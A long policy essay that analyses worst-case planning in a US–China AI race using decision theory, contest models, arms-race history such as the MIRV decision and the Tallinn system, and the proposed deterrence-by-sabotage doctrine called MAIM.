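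Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions must choose this way. One condition, *uncertainty aversion*, is that a person who likes two bets equally finds a mix of them at least as good as either one. For instance, tossing a coin to decide which colour to name for urn B gives a player exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever the urn contains.

The rule makes it possible to say what a worst-case assumption consists of. In the earlier game with two choices, pausing was worth 100 − 80*q* and racing 90 − 40*q*, where *q* was the chance that the rival secretly races. Both values fall as *q* rises, so the worst belief is always the highest *q* in the set:

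| Values of *q* the government admits | Pausing at worst | Racing at worst | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 20% | 84 | 82 | Pause |
| 1% to 30% | 76 | 78 | Race |
| 0% to 100% | 20 | 50 | Race |

The last row is the pure worst-case rule. A government can therefore follow the maxmin rule and still pause if it takes no probability above 25% seriously. Whether it pauses in this game depends on how wide its set of probabilities is, although people who defend a worst-case assumption usually argue for caution in general.

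*Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes two kinds of justification that officials could easily confuse. A choice is "objectively rational" if it is at least as good as the alternative under every probability in the set, and "subjectively rational" if it does at least as well under the maxmin rule. If the set runs from 30% to 60%, racing is objectively rational because it is better under every probability. If the set runs from 1% to 30%, racing is only subjectively rational. Pausing is better under most of the probabilities, but the maxmin rule uses the top of the range.

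### How much to spend against a feared rival

Whether to race is only part of the decision, since a government also has to choose how much to spend. Economists often study this with a *Tullock contest*, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If the prize is worth 1, a player who spends *x* against a rival who spends *y* expects to gain

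*x* ÷ (*x* + *y*) − *x*

A little more effort raises the chance of winning by *y* ÷ (*x* + *y*)² for each unit spent, and each unit costs 1. The player should stop spending when these are equal, which gives

*x* = √*y* − *y*

| Rival's effort | Best reply | Chance of winning | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.21 | 70% | 0.49 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.49 | 0.21 | 30% | 0.09 |
| 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% | 0.04 |

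A player's best-reply effort is highest when the two sides are level. A player who is well ahead would probably win anyway, and one who is far behind would probably lose anyway, so extra effort changes little for either. Economists call the reduced effort of the player who is behind the *discouragement effect*.

A player does worse the more effort its rival makes, so a maxmin player plans for the highest rival effort it considers possible. Suppose the rival's actual effort is 0.09, to which the player's best response is 0.21. If the player thinks the rival's effort could be as high as 0.25, it raises its own to 0.25. If it thinks the rival's effort could be as high as 0.49, its own effort stays at 0.21, and if it thinks the rival's could be as high as 0.64, it cuts its own to 0.16. Pessimism therefore raises effort when the player thinks the rival may be near parity and lowers it when the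 player thinks the rival may be far ahead.

Yet American officials who believed in the missile gap sped up their missile programmes, and it is hard to find a Cold War case in which an alarming estimate made Washington give up. The size of the prize probably explains much of this. If the prize is worth *V* and the rival spends *y*, the best reply is to spend √(*V* × *y*) − *y*, which rises with *y* until the rival spends a quarter of *V*. With a prize of 4, a player spends 0.75 against 0.25, 0.91 against 0.49 and 0.96 against 0.64. Anyone who thinks national survival is at stake values the prize so highly that almost any rival they can imagine would spend less than a quarter of its value, so a higher estimate of the rival's spending leads them to spend more. The belief that winning AI means winning everything thus makes a worst-case estimate of China much more likely to increase spending.

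### When both sides are unsure

In the table above, only one player's beliefs change. Kelsey and Melkonyan (2018), in *Contests with Ambiguity*, work out what happens when all the players are unsure what the others will spend. Their players have a best guess but don't fully trust it, and they value an action by

(1 − δ) × result if the guess is right + δ × [α × worst result + (1 − α) × best result]

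Here δ measures how much a player doubts its guess about its rival, and α measures how pessimistic it is. When both are 1, the player plans only for the worst case. With a δ of 0.5 and an α of 1, a player that guesses its rival will spend 0.25 but fears it could spend 0.64 will spend about 0.22. It would spend 0.25 if it were certain of its guess, and 0.16 if it were certain its rival would spend 0.64.

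If two rivals value the prize equally and both have doubts, each spends less than the quarter of the prize they would spend without ambiguity. This holds for pessimists, who think extra effort is probably wasted, and for optimists, who think it is probably unnecessary. If only one side becomes less sure, both cut their spending, but the doubtful side cuts more and is then less likely to win.

Kelsey and Melkonyan cite some support from a two-player laboratory experiment by other researchers. Players spent more when they moved in turn and could see each other's spending than when they moved at the same time. The result fits the theory because hidden spending is presumably more ambiguous, but moving in turn also changes the game in other ways.

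The results change when there are more than two players, because each competes with the combined effort of all the others and so starts well behind. An optimist who expects the others to spend little sees a close contest and spends more. In one of Kelsey and Melkonyan's examples, the prize is 100 and the players think each rival might spend anything from 5 to 100. Very optimistic players, with an α of 0.1, overspend when there are between 4 and 16 of them. Players with an α of 0.4 overspend only when there are between 5 and 9. Sufficiently pessimistic players always underspend.

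A related paper reaches a similar result through mistaken beliefs. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, study players who overrate the effect of their own effort, and note that this is equivalent to underrating their rivals. They don't consider players who overrate their rivals, but their formula also works for that case. With a prize of 1 and simple costs, each player spends:

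| Number of players | Each thinks rivals are half as effective as they are | Correct beliefs | Each thinks rivals are twice as effective as they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.12 |

In the contest with four players, overrating the others cuts spending by about a third. Exaggerating rivals' strength could make some companies drop out of an AI race among half a dozen of them, but it seems more likely to speed up a race between two governments that each see an enormous prize.

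### Rivals who may want the prize more

In a Tullock contest, the side that spends less still has some chance of winning, but in an *all-pay auction* the highest bidder always wins and the losers pay their bids too. *Ambiguity aversion in the all-pay auction and war of attrition* (Stong, 2018) applies the maxmin rule to bidders who don't know how much their rivals value the prize. As ambiguity grows, bidders who place a low value on the prize bid less, and those who place a high value on it bid more.

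A simple example shows why. Two bidders each value the prize somewhere between 0 and 1. If every value is equally likely, a bidder with value *v* bids *v*² ÷ 2. Suppose that they also consider it possible that high values are more common, so that the chance of facing a rival with a value below *v* is only *v*² instead of *v*. The worst belief for every bidder is then that the rival is probably keen, and the bid becomes 2*v*³ ÷ 3:

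| Bidder's value | Bid if all values are equally likely | Bid under the worst belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

A bidder with a low value expects to lose to a keen rival and saves its money. One with a high value can still win, but has to outbid more keen rivals. Lower costs have the same effect as a higher value in this kind of auction, so the example also applies to doubts about a rival's strength. Applied to states, it suggests that fear of a hidden rival would push the most committed to spend more and the others to give up. Stong also finds that ambiguity can make everyone give up sooner in a *war of attrition*, where the side that holds out longest wins.

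### Fear of the market and fear of the competitor

In the examples so far, the worst case is obviously a rival that spends more or wants the prize more. Hellmann and Thijssen (2018), in *Fear of the Market or Fear of the Competitor?*, study a race where the worst case is less obvious. Two firms can each pay a fixed cost to enter a market, and the first to enter earns more until the other follows. Demand grows unpredictably. At least one firm knows only a range for the average growth rate and uses the maxmin rule.

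For a firm that enters second, the worst case is always the lowest growth rate. For the first firm, slow growth lowers income, but fast growth brings the rival in sooner. Hellmann and Thijssen call these two worries "fear of the market" and "fear of the competitor". While the market is small, the first firm's worst case is slow growth. As the market nears the size at which the rival will enter, the worst case can switch to the highest growth rate.

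The worst case switches only if the rival's entry would cut the first firm's income by enough. The formula puts the threshold at a cut of about 32% if future income loses 10% of its value each year, average growth is somewhere between −1% and 9%, and volatility is 20%.

Hellmann and Thijssen find that firms are less likely to rush to be first if they take into account the danger of early competition than if they only assume the lowest growth rate throughout, because that danger makes being first look less attractive. They also find that a firm without doubts can gain from its rival's doubts.

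An AI company with a lead may never recover the cost of its data centres if progress is slow, and its rivals may soon have the same capability if progress is fast. Neither slow nor fast progress is the worst case for every decision, so an official who says that the country must plan for the worst case in AI should also say which decision the plan is for.

### Doubts about the prize

Deck, Hathaway and colleagues provide direct experimental evidence on ambiguity in contests in *Contests with Ambiguous Prizes*, a December 2025 working paper, though the ambiguity concerns the prize and not the rival. They first measured how participants felt about risk and ambiguity, then compared Tullock contests in which the prize had a certain value, known odds or unknown odds.

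Participants invested significantly less when the odds were unknown (ambiguity) than when they were known (risk). Compared with a certain prize, risk seems to have raised investment.

This is relevant to the AI race because nobody knows what superintelligence would be worth to the winner. If governments behave like the participants, doubt about the prize should make them somewhat less eager to race. The experiment did not test how people react to a rival whose strength is hidden, and a model of that reaction would have to let doubt about the prize interact with doubt about the rival.

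### What carries over to AI

No published model of an AI race appears to apply the maxmin rule to a player's beliefs about a rival. For instance, each state in Roussel and colleagues' moratorium model maximises its ordinary expected payoff.

In the earlier example of a cautious leader, the gap was either 0.4 or 0.1, and a safety level of 0.8 was better than 0.2 unless the small gap was at least 80% likely. A leader using the maxmin rule would also choose 0.8 if every probability it considered plausible for the small gap was below 80%. It would drop to 0.2 only if it considered a probability of 80% or more plausible.

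The discouragement effect applies less well to Armstrong's model. Players in a Tullock contest use up their effort even when they lose. In Armstrong's model, only the winner's safety level matters, so a team that cuts corners and loses is no worse off for having cut them. A team therefore has little reason to be careful, however far behind it is.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, an unsafe choice moved a player forward one and a half steps instead of one, and players who fell behind kept making unsafe choices. Someone who wrongly believes that a rival is far ahead might therefore spend less on AI and still take more risks with it.

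### Objections to the maxmin rule

One objection to choosing the action with the best worst-case result is that this rule sometimes can't separate the options. *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types using the MINthenMAX Decision Model* (2016) calls it "too coarse" for some games in which players don't know what kind of rival they face. Suppose a government thinks China may already have a model so strong that the race is over. Racing and pausing then have the same worst result, so the rule gives no reason to prefer either. A sufficiently extreme worst case therefore undermines the worst-case argument for racing. The paper's remedy is to compare the best results of the tied actions.

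The rule can also make evidence useless, depending on the planner's initial beliefs. Suppose a government thinks the chance that its rival is secretly racing is between 5% and 50%. It then runs a search that would detect a secret programme 80% of the time, and finds nothing. Updating each end of the range by Bayes' rule gives about 1% and 17%. In the game above, the government would have raced before the search and would pause after it. But if its initial range had extended to 100%, the top would still be 100% after any number of searches that could miss a programme. Hellmann and Thijssen acknowledge that the kind of ambiguity in their model leaves no room for learning.

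Many people also find the rule too pessimistic. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951 that people should weigh the best expected result against the worst, and Moscati shows that Ellsberg drew on this idea. Leonard Savage suggested minimising the greatest possible regret instead. Kelsey and Melkonyan's formula is similar to Hurwicz's, and its (1 − δ) term also keeps the best guess in the calculation. The formula seems closer to how Ellsberg thought sensible people behave.

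The most serious objection is that the decision depends on which beliefs the planner considers, and the rule doesn't say how to choose them. Hellmann and Thijssen describe the set of beliefs as "subjectively chosen". In the game above, a single analyst who raises the top of the range from 20% to 30% changes the decision, even if no colleague agrees. People who gain from a race have an interest in adding such an analyst.

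What the government is pessimistic about matters as much as the range of values it considers. If it considers values of *q* up to 50%, pausing is worth 60 at worst and racing 70, so it races. But if it also accepts that it may have underestimated its own AI, and that racing might carry up to a 20% extra chance of a disaster that leaves it with nothing, racing is worth only 56 at worst, so under the same rule it pauses. A government that assumes the worst about China but uses its best guess about the safety of its own models isn't applying the maxmin rule consistently.

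## How precaution can create the threat it feared

A rival can see chip orders, cancelled slowdowns and speeches about winning, and it may respond by building things it would not otherwise have built. A planner who applies the maxmin rule usually ignores this response, because the planner treats the rival's hidden strength as fixed.

Political scientists call the underlying problem the *security dilemma*, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe (Jervis, 1978, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*). A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours. But Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, and that navy could also raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies, whatever the British intended.

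Jervis thinks the security dilemma is much worse when leaders do not understand it. They assume the rival knows they are peaceful, so they take its objections to their weapons as proof of bad intentions. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that any nation claiming the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". Such leaders also believe extra arms cost only money, so when in doubt they buy more.

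Governments may not even consider restraint. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built a railway, if Russia did and if both did, and it favoured building. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

### From a suspicion to a real programme

In the invented example of countries A and B, A planned for a 5% chance that B had a secret model and was only one month behind. B responded to A's chip order by starting an unannounced programme. Suppose B now hides the programme by moving engineers off published work and buying chips through shell companies.

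A's analysts notice that well-known researchers have gone quiet and that some chips have disappeared from the records. They raise their estimate of the chance of the secret model from 5% to 20%, and of a smaller hidden stock of chips from 25% to 30%. A's best guess of its lead falls from 6.9 to 5.7 months (0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 1). A government that plans on its best guess would have approved the six-month slowdown at the start, but would now reject it.

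The people who assumed the worst persuaded A to take the steps that led B to start the programme. They will still feel vindicated, and the evidence now supports more caution.

### A model of two cautious sides

A simple model shows how much difference such margins can make. Suppose each side wants 10 units of some capability for its own reasons, and adds 0.6 units for every unit it thinks the other side has. If both see accurately, they settle at the level *x* where

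*x* = 10 + 0.6*x*, so *x* = 25

Now suppose each side adds 50% to its estimate in case the other is hiding something, although neither is. Each then builds 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 units for every unit the other has:

*x* = 10 + 0.9*x*, so *x* = 100

With a 70% margin, each unit one side builds causes the other to build 1.02 units, so there is no level at which both stop. In the table, both sides start at 25, and each responds once per round to the other's latest level.

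| Margin both sides add | Level after ten rounds | Level where they settle |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | 25 |
| 20% | 35 | 36 |
| 50% | 74 | 100 |
| 60% | 100 | 250 |
| 70% | 140 | None |

With a 50% margin, each side starts with 25 units and suspects the other of having 37.5. After two rounds, each actually has 39, more than the other first suspected, and each now suspects the other of having 59.

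If only one side adds the 50% margin, it settles at about 41 units and the other at about 35. Their combined total is 26 units higher than if both estimated accurately, compared with 150 higher when both add the margin. A government can therefore limit the buildup by keeping its own estimates accurate, even if its rival does not.

The results depend heavily on the 0.6. If each side built only 0.2 units for each unit it saw, each would settle at 12.5 units with accurate estimates and about 14 with the 50% margin. Exaggeration would then waste some money without starting a spiral. The model simplifies equations that the English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson devised between the world wars. It leaves out budget limits, which eventually stop real governments from building more.

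It also leaves out any thought about why the other side is building, which game theorists have added. Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström showed in 2004 that a small chance of facing a rival determined to arm can be enough to make everyone arm. Suppose 5% of governments would arm whatever happened. The others would rather not, but each will arm if the chance of facing an armed rival exceeds its limit, and these limits are spread evenly between 0% and 50%. Those with limits below 5% arm too, which raises the share of governments arming to 14.5%. That alarms others, and the share rises to about 33%, then 67%, then 100%. If all the reluctant governments could tolerate a 10% chance, the share could stay at 5%.

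Baliga and Sjöström also found that talking can greatly reduce the risk if states determined to arm are rare enough. Andrew Kydd, who focuses more on actions than talk, argues that a state can win a suspicious rival's trust by making a concession that an aggressor would find too damaging, citing Mikhail Gorbachev's arms cuts in the late 1980s as an example.

### Multiple warheads and the Tallinn system

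In July 1964, an American satellite took the first photographs of the suspected missile defence in the north-western Soviet Union. They showed two unfamiliar missile sites under construction, one outside Tallinn in Estonia. Manteuffel writes in *An enigma behind the curtain* that analysts could see buildings, roads and fences but no missiles or radars. That November, American officials decided to put several independently aimed warheads (MIRVs) on each missile. A few weeks later, the intelligence agencies wrote in their annual estimate that it was too early to judge what the sites were for.

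MIRVs were attractive because they would work however good the Soviet defence was. Decoys might fail, but if the Soviets had 100 interceptors, an attacker with 150 warheads could be sure of getting at least 50 through.

The Soviets built more than 100 of these sites, each with 18 to 30 launchers, while American agencies argued about them. By 1967 the CIA was convinced that the system could shoot down only aircraft and similar targets. The missile had wings, which are useful only inside the atmosphere, and analysts had found no storage sites for the nuclear warheads that a missile interceptor would need. Air Force intelligence replied that the system could defend large areas against ballistic missiles. A CIA officer pointed out in an internal memo that the Air Force stood to gain a new missile, Minuteman III, though the Air Force was also responsible for getting through any Soviet defence.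 Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2004) reports that only six of the roughly 30 complexes operating in 1968 were close enough to the large Soviet radars to have a possible role in missile defence.

The last formal objections to the CIA's view disappeared in 1971. By then the United States had tested MIRVs and deployed them on Minuteman III, at a cost of around $12 billion. The Soviets later exported the Tallinn missile to several countries, and it proved unable to stop ballistic missiles. Manteuffel suggests the Soviets may have developed it to counter the B-70, a fast, high-flying American bomber that never entered service, in which case each side was preparing for weapons the other did not have.

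The Soviets deployed their own MIRVs on land in 1975 and on submarines in 1978. The Russian experts Alexei Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin argue that American MIRVs pushed them to do so, according to South Asian Voices' *SAV Review Series*. Supporters of MIRVs gave defensive reasons for them, but the weapons looked more threatening than those reasons suggested. In 1967 the Pentagon official Paul Nitze testified that ten 50-kiloton warheads would destroy 1.2 to 1.7 times as many hardened missile silos as one 10-megaton warhead. Within a few years of the Soviet deployment, American politicians were worried about the safety of their own silos, as McNamara had been in 1965.

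*The Origin of MIRV*, a case study of American weapons decisions, disputes the first step in this story. It quotes John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, who said planners in 1961 and 1962 had found more Soviet targets than they had Minuteman missiles and wanted to split each missile's payload to cover them. The physicist Richard Garwin recalled that McNamara wanted MIRVs to get through a future Soviet defence, while the military wanted more warheads. McNamara also used MIRVs to resist demands for more missiles and for an American missile defence.

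A 1972 treaty restricted missile defences, but the United States kept its MIRVs. If MIRVs had been only a precaution against Soviet defences, the country would have had good reason to give them up. The discovery near Tallinn therefore seems to have sped up a programme that already had other supporters. A worst-case estimate can do a lot of harm because officials rarely cancel a popular weapon when the threat that justified it disappears.

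### Whether arms races follow this pattern

In his 1967 speech, McNamara both recommended planning for a worst plausible case and described an "action-reaction phenomenon" that fuels arms races. In a passage that Arms Control Wonk reprints, he said that even "realistically potential actions" on one side necessarily cause reactions on the other. He apparently saw no conflict between the two ideas, perhaps because he thought a fixed target for retaliation would limit the American response.

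Wohlstetter (1974), in *Rivals, But No "Race"*, argued that this supposed iron law was "made in fact of plastic". McNamara's own decision against a heavy defence of American cities showed that anticipating a reaction could lead to restraint. In the 1950s, the United States spent heavily on defence against bombers partly because it underestimated how soon Soviet missiles would matter. Wohlstetter also found that by most relevant measures American strategic budgets and forces had shrunk since the mid-1950s, which is hard to describe as racing.

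*The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021) is the main later critique. It comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, which supports modernising American nuclear weapons. It quotes President Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, who said of the Soviets that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build", and it found no evidence that American restraint led to Soviet restraint. Many of the interviewees were former officials who had worked on the weapons in question, so their agreement is not very surprising. But the Pentagon's 1981 history of the competition also rejected a simple cycle and described "complex patterns of mutual influence".

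A 1995 study for the Pentagon, which Trachtenberg and colleagues also cite, found that the Soviets did respond to American advances in technology, but that the number of weapons they built depended mainly on the needs of their own arms industry. In the model above, this would mean replacing the 10 with a large figure and the 0.6 with a small one. The MIRV case fits this finding because the Soviets copied the technology, but the size of their missile force had other causes.

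Mistaking an aggressive rival for a frightened one can also be disastrous. Jervis notes that British leaders in the 1930s, who partly blamed the First World War on misunderstandings, treated Hitler as though he had limited and legitimate grievances. Jervis prefers remedies that don't depend on guessing a rival's character. States that can survive being cheated can wait for clearer evidence, and breaking a large agreement into small steps limits what either side loses if the other cheats. A slowdown in AI could work this way, with each side delaying for a few weeks and checking on the other before extending the delay.

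### What a worst-case planner in Beijing would see

Chinese planners have better public evidence of their rival's hidden capabilities than American planners do, since American companies are known to keep strong models in-house for months. The earlier worst-case estimate for Washington, which left out the possibility of a secret breakthrough in methods, put China four months ahead of the best unreleased American model. A similar estimate for Beijing could start with the eight-month gap that CAISI found for DeepSeek V4, add seven months for the time American companies might hold a model back, and subtract one month for China's own unreleased progress, which would put China 14 months behind. The two estimates are 18 months apart, and each government would think it was behind if it believed its own.

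American precautions can add to this fear. Anthropic's Mythos was so good at finding weaknesses in software that the White House set up what ChinaTalk quotes as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Americans can reasonably see this as protection against hackers, but a suspicious official in Beijing could see a period in which the American government has a hacking tool that China cannot examine.

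Export controls can also be read in two ways. American officials say they want to keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons, while Chinese officials regularly accuse Washington of trying to contain their country's development. The 2024 call for an American "Manhattan Project-like" programme was only a recommendation, but Beijing may take it as seriously as Washington took China's 2017 plan for AI leadership.

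China has shown some signs of becoming more secretive. Besides possibly limiting foreign access to its best models, it reportedly advised leading AI researchers in early 2025 to avoid travelling to the United States. One of ChinaTalk's fictional scenarios imagines Beijing copying the American arrangement for Mythos. Ministries and state companies get a powerful new model first and use it to fix their own systems and look for ways into foreign ones. The public release is then delayed because no official wants to be blamed if something goes wrong. Analysts in Washington would see only that a Chinese company had stopped releasing its best work, and could easily mistake bureaucratic caution for a secret programme.

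### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the fear of a rival's breakthrough to keep both sides in check. Wang is the executive who said DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. Their argument, as summarised in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), has three steps:

1. A country that alone had superintelligence would probably dominate the others.
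2. The major powers understand this and watch one another's projects.
3. A state that sees a rival getting close will sabotage the project, with cyberattacks at first and missiles if necessary.

The expectation of sabotage should discourage anyone from racing ahead. This idea is called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

MAIM threatens action against a rival's progress, which outsiders have to infer, whereas the attacks that nuclear deterrence threatens to punish are usually hard to miss. AI Frontiers gives an example of a false alarm in which China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud service and Washington mistakes this for part of a race to superintelligence. Sabotage could then lead to retaliation. In an example of the opposite error, American spies count chips and data centres correctly but miss a new model design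 that needs far fewer of them. AI Frontiers adds that progress may come too quickly for spies to follow, that many separate laboratories are hard to watch, and that spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal from it.

Even good monitoring would eventually produce false alarms. If each of two governments had an independent 5% chance each year of mistaking an ordinary project for a dangerous one, the chance of at least one mistake over ten years would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Most alarms need not end in an attack, since officials could ask for more evidence. But a government that expects its rival to attack by mistake has a reason to strike first, and one that thinks missing a real project would be fatal will be reluctant to wait for more evidence.

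Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, is less pessimistic about escalation, because a state would probably start with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, leaving time to negotiate. But he doubts that MAIM would happen at all. His personal estimate is a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happened, a 60% chance that America would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. He also notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that present methods will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might not recognise the danger in time.

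MAIM depends on each side's projects being visible and vulnerable, yet it gives both sides a reason to hide them. Delaney points out that America could respond to sabotage by moving AI development into hardened underground sites or spreading it over many places. From outside, either move would look like the secret programme that MAIM is supposed to prevent. He also suggests that MAIM's supporters might not want the strongest cybersecurity, because weaker protection helps rivals monitor projects and makes cyberattacks more effective. Weaker protection would also make the models easier for a rival to steal.

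The role-playing game *Intelligence Rising*, in which teams play governments and AI companies, provides some evidence of how people behave under this kind of pressure. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games. It reports that races often divided the players into national blocs, that the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI, and that players often deceived one another even after agreeing to slow down. These findings are based on the recollections of the game's facilitators, who designed it partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so they are better evidence that such a crisis is easy to imagine than that it is likely.

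### How much Chinese policy responds to America

Some Chinese decisions are clearly reactions to American policy. In December 2024 Beijing banned exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking, to the United States a day after Washington tightened chip controls. Those controls also gave Chinese companies a much stronger reason to buy from Huawei. The reported plan to restrict foreign access came within months of the White House's restrictions on American models, though the timing alone does not prove a connection.

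Other parts of Chinese policy predate the American controls of October 2022 or have domestic causes. China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, and its plan for AI leadership also came before the controls. Its companies compete with one another as well as with the Americans, and publish their model weights largely to win users. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for laws, monitoring and early warning to keep AI under human control. The Communist Party would have its own reasons to want that whatever America did.

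Chinese companies learn so much from American models that an American slowdown would probably slow them too, even if Beijing did not trust it. China would probably keep building if America cut back, but more slowly, so Brown's remark about the Soviets may be only half right about China.

On this evidence, American moves probably have more effect on which chips China uses and how much it discloses than on whether it builds advanced AI. If so, China's overall effort would respond only weakly to those moves, closer to 0.2 than 0.6 in the model, and a runaway spiral would be less likely than the one-sided warnings suggest. But less Chinese disclosure would make American estimates more uncertain even if China built nothing extra.

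## When assuming the worst is justified

McNamara's pessimistic missile forecast of 1965 served the United States well when the Soviets built faster than expected. MIRVs, which grew partly out of a similar pessimism, ended up endangering American missile silos. Both began with a worst-case estimate, so the estimate alone can't tell a government whether to act on it. Much depends on the precaution. Acting as though the worst plausible estimate were true makes most sense when:

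1. being caught unprepared would do severe and lasting harm;
2. responding would take longer than the warning a government can expect;
3. the precaution costs little if the fear is false, counting lost safety work as a cost;
4. the rival has little reason to see the precaution as a threat;
5. the government can reverse the precaution later;
6. nobody can reduce the uncertainty much before the decision.

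The case for racing usually rests on the harm of losing and the lack of warning. These are good reasons to prepare, but they don't show that racing is the right preparation, and a precaution that alarms the rival can be worse than none. Suppose a hidden programme would do 100 units of damage and has a 5% chance of existing, for an expected loss of 5. A precaution that halves the damage but adds a certain loss of 1 unit cuts the expected loss to 3.5 (1 + 0.5 × 5). But if the precaution might provoke the rival into starting a programme, and this raises the chance to 10%, the expected loss becomes 6 (1 + 0.5 × 10).

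### Three decision rules

In the earlier game with two choices, the payoffs were 100 if both sides paused, 50 if both raced, 90 for racing alone and 20 for pausing alone. A government that maximises its expected payoff pauses if it thinks the chance that its rival is secretly racing is below 25%, while one that follows the maxmin rule races.

*Minimax regret*, the rule Savage suggested, also ignores probabilities. A government's regret is the difference between what it got and the most it could have got had it known what the rival would do. Racing leaves a regret of 10 (100 − 90) if the rival was honest, and pausing leaves a regret of 30 (50 − 20) if the rival was racing. Under this rule, the government chooses the option with the smaller maximum regret, which is again racing.

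Now suppose the government would probably discover the cheating in time to start its own programme again, so that pausing alone is worth 45 instead of 20. The regret from pausing falls to 5, and the rules no longer agree:

| Rule | Pausing alone is worth 20 | Pausing alone is worth 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Pause if the chance of secret racing is below 25% | Pause if it is below about 67% |
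| Maxmin | Race | Race |
| Minimax regret | Race | Pause |

The 67% is the value of *q*, the chance that the rival is secretly racing, at which pausing (100 − 55*q*) and racing (90 − 40*q*) have the same expected payoff.

In a game like this one, minimax regret always gives the same answer as assuming a 50% chance of cheating, and maxmin the same answer as assuming 100%, so neither rule really avoids guessing a probability. Maxmin also gives no weight to the recovery. A government using it would pause only if pausing alone became better than racing against a racing rival, which early detection can hardly achieve. A government committed to maxmin therefore has no reason to pay for inspections in this game, unless they could rule out cheating altogether.

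Minimax regret makes more sense for a government that distrusts every probability estimate, because it at least includes the loss from racing when the rival is honest. But a government that believes the chance of cheating is 5% should use that number. At 5%, pausing is worth 96 and racing 88, even with no recovery.

### Sorting the precautions

The grades in this table are judgments about how well each precaution meets the conditions, on the evidence so far.

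| Precaution | Cost if the fear is false | How the rival probably sees it | Reversible? | Case for assuming the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | Money, slower work | Mostly harmless | Yes | Strong |
| Intelligence collection | Money, some friction | Unwelcome but expected | Yes | Strong |
| Defensive cyber and biological measures | Money | Mostly harmless | Yes | Strong |
| Export controls | Lost sales, retaliation | An attempt at containment | Partly | Mixed |
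| Faster frontier development | Less time for safety work | A bid for dominance | Hardly | Weak |
| Sabotage | Possible war | An attack | No | Very weak |

Securing model weights is worth doing even if the rival is hiding nothing, since criminals steal too. It also protects the lead that makes slowing down possible. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI, lists weight security among the things that reduce catastrophic risk. But deterrence by sabotage needs security that keeps terrorists out while still letting governments see each other's progress. A company could partly meet both needs by guarding its weights closely and letting outsiders see how many chips it runs.

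Intelligence can reduce this uncertainty directly, and we can use the game to estimate how much that is worth. If the chance of secret racing is 30% and pausing alone is worth 20, the best choice is to race, for an expected payoff of 78. Suppose a search beforehand would find 80% of secret programmes and never raise a false alarm. The government could then race if the search found something and pause if it didn't, for an expected payoff of 0.24 × 50 + 0.70 × 100 + 0.06 × 20 = 83.2. So the search is worth about 5 points. If the chance of secret racing were 1%, the search would be worth less than half a point, because the government would be fairly safe pausing without it.

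Patching software, stockpiling medicines and detecting outbreaks early help whether the threat comes from a hidden Chinese model, a public model or an ordinary criminal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is pessimistic about relying on defence, since biological weapons seem much easier to build than to defend against. That is a good argument against relying on defence alone, but a government that fears a surprise attack still has good reason to strengthen its defences. Some of this work could also help with attacks, because a model that finds flaws in a government's own software can find them in other people's.

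Chorev and Predd ask for contingency planning, which meets the conditions even more easily because keeping a plan ready takes few resources.

Export controls are harder to evaluate. They lower the worst case by limiting how many chips a rival can hide, but they can also make estimates of its chip supply less certain. Analysts can count China's legal imports far more precisely than its smuggled chips, so a ban that pushes some legal buyers to smugglers reduces China's supply but makes Washington's estimate of it less precise.

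Controls are also only partly reversible, because China keeps whatever chip industry it builds in response. In November 2026 Trump said that if America didn't sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators had predicted the same effect in July. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China's own chips are probably many years behind. If he is right, losing the legal sales does less harm in the short run. The controls do look hostile to Beijing, whose commerce ministry threatened countermeasures that same month, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

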